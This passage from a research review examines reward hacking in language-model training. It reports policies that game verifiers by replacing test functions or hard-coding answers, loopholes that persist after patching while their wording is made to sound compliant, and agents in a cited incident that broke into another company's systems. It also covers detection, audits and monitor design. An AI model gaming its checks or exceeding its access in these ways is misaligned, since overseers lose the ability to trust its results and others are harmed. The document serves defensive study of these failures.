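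The growth rate also changes during training. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, derive a formula for it when the verifier is fixed and accepts every correct answer. Let p be the share of answers that the verifier accepts, and q the share of those that are hacks. For each kind of answer, there is an average direction in which the weights must move to make it more likely. Call these directions h for hacks, g for correct answers and n for rejected answers. The log-odds of a hack against a correct answer then change at the rate

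p(1 − p) · [(h − g)·(g − n) + q·|h − g|²]

The first term in the brackets is positive when the change that favours correct answers over rejected ones also favours hacks over correct answers. The second term grows with q, so hacking tends to accelerate as it spreads. The real curve may therefore start more slowly than the logistic curve and then rise faster, which would leave less time after the exploit becomes visible than the table suggests.

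### Delaying the onset

A developer can also gain time by choosing a training set-up in which exploits take over later. Deng and colleagues try to predict when this will happen before the main run. They define onset as the first step at which at least half the rollouts contain the exploit, which is a later point than the log-reading agent was looking for.

They collected 325 GRPO runs on programming problems, using two small models and 33 training recipes. Each recipe fixes the starting model, the order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of attempts per problem. In most runs, the policy could cheat by replacing the test function. In the others, it could cheat by hard-coding the answers to visible examples.

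The simulator stores three probabilities for each training problem: that the policy solves it, hacks it or does something else. At each simulated step it draws outcomes from these probabilities, scores them roughly as GRPO would, and adjusts the probabilities for all the problems, including those outside the current batch, because reinforcing an exploit on one problem can make it more likely on others. The simulator learns the strength of these effects from real runs.

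Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model and used it to predict the median onset for eight recipes on a 4-billion-parameter model. Its estimates were off by 11.3% on average, compared with 23.5% for estimates from five real runs of the same recipe. One recipe contributed zero error to both averages, probably because its runs never reached onset and the researchers recorded the last step instead. Without it, the simulator's average error is about 13%. The ten small runs took about as much computing as three runs of the larger model.

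How often the starting model hacked did not determine the onset of hacking. More attempts per problem made it earlier, probably because the policy had more chances to find a rare exploit. Putting easy problems first, a common practice, also made hacking take over sooner than many other orders. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order leaves the hard problems until late in training, when few correct answers compete with the exploit. Wong and colleagues found that easier problems reduce hacking, which is compatible with this explanation because they made the whole training set easier instead of postponing the hard problems.

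The researchers then used the simulator to choose four new orderings of the same problems. In real training, the onset of reward hacking came 96.6% later on average than with four ordinary orderings, and the policy solved slightly more problems honestly before that point.

A later onset doesn't necessarily give an audit more time to react, because the exploit may go from 1% to 50% just as quickly once it starts to spread. The simulator also needs earlier runs that contain the exploit and a detector that can label it, so it cannot warn of an exploit that nobody has seen.

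### A policy that keeps searching after each patch

Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, tested what happens when a policy keeps training while another model patches its exploits. Their sandbox, SocioHack, contains 72 simulated rule systems. Thirty-two recreate real regulations as they stood before the authorities closed known loopholes. Another 20 contain planted loopholes, and the last 20 retell those 20 in fictional worlds.

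The policy, Qwen3-30B-A3B, reads the rules, the scoring system and the patches so far, and writes a strategy for getting a high score. Nobody tells it to look for loopholes. A stronger model, Gemini 3 Flash, works out which actions the strategy involves, simulates the results and calculates the score. It also writes a patch in plain language for each loophole that succeeds, and the program adds the patch to the next prompt. A strategy that violates a patch earns nothing, and one that beats the previous best score earns a bonus.

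After ten rounds of six strategies on each historical system, the policy had rediscovered 61.25% of the real patches, and 90.85% of the strategies it found matched one. Without training, the same model found 42.81% when it saw the growing list of patches and 53.75% when the researchers sampled all 60 strategies at once, so it had already learned about many of the loopholes beforehand. Some are well known, such as booking a cheaper connecting flight and getting off at the layover. On the planted and fictional systems, training did no better than the best method without it.

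Heavier penalties barely helped. Liu and colleagues multiplied the points that a strategy loses for bad outcomes, such as a suspended account, by factors from 0 to 20. Higher factors delayed the first successful loophole, but the policy still found most of the historical loopholes. This is probably partly because a strategy that avoids the bad outcomes loses no points at any factor.

They also extended training from 10 to 100 rounds on five of the historical systems:

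| Rule system | Distinct loopholes found | Round with the best score | Pass rate in the last round | Real patches rediscovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government procurement | 46 | 50 | 0% | 80% |
| Airline tickets | 65 | 0 | 17% | 70% |
| Basketball salary cap | 12 | 36 | 0% | 30% |
| Drug patents | 64 | 12 | 0% | 70% |
| Credit cards | 32 | 1 | 0% | 80% |

The policy kept finding new loopholes through all 100 rounds. Later strategies often used the same loophole as earlier ones, in language that sounded more compliant with the patches. Liu and colleagues conclude that the search and the patching never stabilise.

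The pass rates make this less clear. In four of the five systems, no strategy passed in the last round, and a rate of 17% would be one strategy out of six. The patches may have closed the loopholes, or they may have become so numerous that no strategy could satisfy them all, as when the fixers on KernelBench blocked all honest work. The researchers did not check whether an honest strategy would still have passed. The patches also left the scoring system unchanged, so each loophole would have earned as much reward as before if the policy could word it acceptably.

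*Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (2026) describes a similar experiment with rubrics. An attacker looks for a bad answer that scores well, a program adds criteria to the rubric, and the attacker tries again. After the first repair, the attacker found a new exploit in 247 of 293 cases. Only 22% of the repaired rubrics ended up with no exploit the attacker could find. Even so, a model trained with these extra rounds scored 53.3% instead of 50.6% overall, and 42.7% instead of 37.0% on difficult tasks. The loop seems to have stopped after two rounds, since the total of 540 exploits equals the 293 from the first plus the 247 from the second. More rounds might have closed more gaps.

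### Can any proxy be unhackable?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a mathematical reason to expect that patching will never be complete. They call a proxy hackable if some policy scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, the proxy is unhackable, and increasing the proxy reward can never decrease the true reward.

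In the paper's example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each with a true value of 1 point. If the proxy counts only the attic, cleaning just the attic earns 1 proxy point for a true value of 1, while cleaning the other two rooms earns 0 proxy points for a true value of 2, so this proxy is hackable. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable as long as the robot either cleans each room or doesn't.

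The second proxy fails if the robot can also act at random. Cleaning only the attic earns 1 proxy point and has a true value of 1. Always cleaning the kitchen and tossing a coin to decide about the attic earns, on average, half a proxy point and a true value of 1.5. The proxy therefore ranks the worse policy higher.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. When the available policies include all small changes to the probabilities of a policy's actions, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same score. This is because a policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation, and two such sums can agree about every small change only if they rank all policies identically. Restricting the proof to policies that act predictably would not help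 language models, which choose each token at random according to learned probabilities.

Useful unhackable proxies do exist when there are only finitely many policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a condition in the theorem behind this result: the policies' visit counts, which record how often each policy takes each action, must not all lie on one line. This excludes the case of only two policies, whose visit counts always lie on one line. If the true reward ranks the two differently, a proxy must either rank them the same way, reverse them or score them equally, which makes it equivalent to the true reward, hackable or useless, respectively.

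The first theorem applies to each revised proxy, so every revision will misrank some pair of policies unless it ranks all policies correctly. But the theorem does not give the size of the mistake or the chance that training will reach it. It also counts harmless cases, such as an excellent policy that the proxy underrates and training would never find. Skalse and colleagues themselves write that "*hackability* is far from a guarantee of hacking". A defence that updates itself needs only to correct a mistake before the policy reaches it, and the theorem does not rule that out.

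*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) describes a method for repeatedly updating a proxy reward. The method trains a policy on a human-written reward, asks for preferences between that policy's behaviour and a reference policy's, learns a correction to add to the reward, and repeats. The paper proves that once the trained policy stops changing between rounds, it is at least as good as the reference policy, and the repaired reward is unhackable with respect to those two policies.

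That guarantee is narrow, and its proof assumes error-free preferences between all the behaviours of the two policies. In tests on simulated traffic, pandemic and insulin control, and on a small grid game, the method matched or beat every alternative within the preference budget. But in the insulin task, further training on the repaired reward eventually made the policy worse.

### Why a revision needs outside information

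Moya and colleagues prove that hacking cannot be detected from a log that contains only the verifier's rewards and whatever a program can calculate from them and the policy. The verifier gives the same rewards whether all the answers it accepts are correct or some are hacks, so training follows the same course and produces the same kind of log. A monitor that uses only this log must therefore raise the alarm equally often in both cases.

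The detectors in earlier sections avoid this limit by adding an assumption or a judgement. TRACE, which measures reasoning effort, adds the assumption that cheating takes less work, and GRIFT adds a reader's judgement about sample answers. The result still shows that logging more of the same data won't help.

Their remedy is to audit some of the accepted answers for correctness and push the policy away from the hacks that the audits find, without slowing the rise in acceptance. They tested it on a 0.5-billion-parameter model that had to replace digits in a sequence according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt included a hint with only those two digits correct. Under ordinary GRPO, the verifier ended up accepting 99.4% of answers, but only 2.2% were correct. Auditing every accepted answer raised the share of correct answers to 97.2%, and auditing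 a random quarter raised it to 95.2%.

That is encouraging, because a defence may not need to check everything. But these audits were always right, and the task had one simple exploit. A quarter of accepted answers is also a lot to audit, about 3,100 per step if half of a step's 25,000 rollouts passed.

### Reasons to expect that defences can keep up

Zhong and colleagues found similar exploit patterns across many tasks when they built the hacker–fixer loop, so one repair can protect tasks that nobody has attacked yet.

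The defender can also have more information than the policy. Zhong and colleagues let a weaker model read the verifier's code so that it could anticipate attacks by stronger models. Beren Millidge adds that a verifier can keep an archive of all past hacks, while the policy retains them only through changes to its weights.

Millidge also argues that current systems are far from any theoretical limit. In the Hugging Face incident, any reasonable judge would have known that breaking into another company's systems was wrong, but that knowledge never reached the program that assigned the reward. Some of the agents could also score only by cheating, because the files they needed for their tasks were missing.

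Millidge's proposal resembles a court system, with several partly independent sources of information:

- **Appeals.** The policy can report that a task is impossible or the verifier is wrong. It must attach evidence and state the probability that the appeal will succeed. Its penalty is the Brier score, the squared difference between that probability and the outcome. A policy that claims 90% loses 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong, so bluffing is expensive.
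- **Confessions.** After the task, the policy reports any cheating and estimates the chance that the verifier noticed. It earns a separate reward for an accurate report, which must not affect how it does the task. A confirmed hack that the policy expected the verifier to miss would be a newly discovered exploit.
- **Random audits.** A stronger judge occasionally checks cases in which the verifier and the confession agree that nothing happened.

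Millidge calls these ideas speculative and has not tested them. The goal is to make hacking harder than doing the task, which is less demanding than making the reward unhackable.

### Reasons to doubt it

Adding a monitor does not change the basic problem, as Millidge also points out, because the policy then trains on the verifier's reward combined with the monitor's verdict, which is another imperfect proxy. But some proxies are much harder to exploit than others, and a defence only has to last until the training run ends.

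The defenders may also share blind spots. Wong and colleagues found that judges kept in reserve lost accuracy almost as fast as the one in use, and Wang, Tian and colleagues warn that an evaluator and a policy that adapt to each other can settle on shared shortcuts. Random audits help only if the auditor makes different mistakes. Tests that run code are a better safeguard against this than another language model because their errors have a different source, but many tasks have no such test.

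Patching may also select for subtler exploits. SocioHack's later strategies often sounded more compliant with the patches, which makes them harder for a reader to recognise. The study changed only the text of the rules, so it may exaggerate this effect for defences that change the reward itself. The policy trained on the historical systems also found more loopholes in the planted and fictional systems than policies trained directly on those, by more than 15 percentage points in the best case. A shared pool of repairs therefore has to keep up with a policy that is getting better at finding loopholes in general.

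Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, argue that evaluation must fall further behind as agents gain tools. They model an agent with limited effort and an evaluator that can check only some aspects of its work, and prove that the agent will put too little effort into the rest. The number of aspects grows with the combinations of tools, while the evaluation budget grows at most in proportion to the number of tools. With 10 tools there are 45 possible pairs, and with 100 there are 4,950.

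This argument is strongest against a defence that checks for each kind of behaviour separately. Isolating the verifier blocks many routes to it at once, whatever tools the agent uses, but the agent can still submit work that passes the tests without doing the task.

### Where the two sides disagree

Both sides accept that some exploits will always remain, but they disagree partly about whether the important ones run out. In the hacker–fixer experiments, the later rounds did little against Claude Opus 5's own attacks but still helped against attacks that used the verifier's code. SocioHack's policy was still finding loopholes after 100 rounds. The number of flaws may be manageable in a verifier for a fixed programming task but not in a set of rules written in ordinary language.

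Another disagreement is about the supply of correct labels. Millidge is pessimistic about the long run because information about what people want is scarce. Moya and colleagues' experiment suggests that a modest share of audits can be enough, but only where an auditor can establish the right answer. In ambiguous cases, people may disagree about what counts as a hack, and more computing power won't settle it.

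The two sides also make different assumptions about speed. If better models find exploits in fewer steps, an audit has less time to catch them. The same models can read logs and write repairs faster, though testing a repair against honest work still takes time. In the logistic illustration, cutting the delay from 50 steps to 25 reduces an exploit's share from 48% to 9% when the audit catches it at 1%. Even a modest gain in speed would therefore help a defence greatly, provided that its detector can recognise the exploit while it is still rare.
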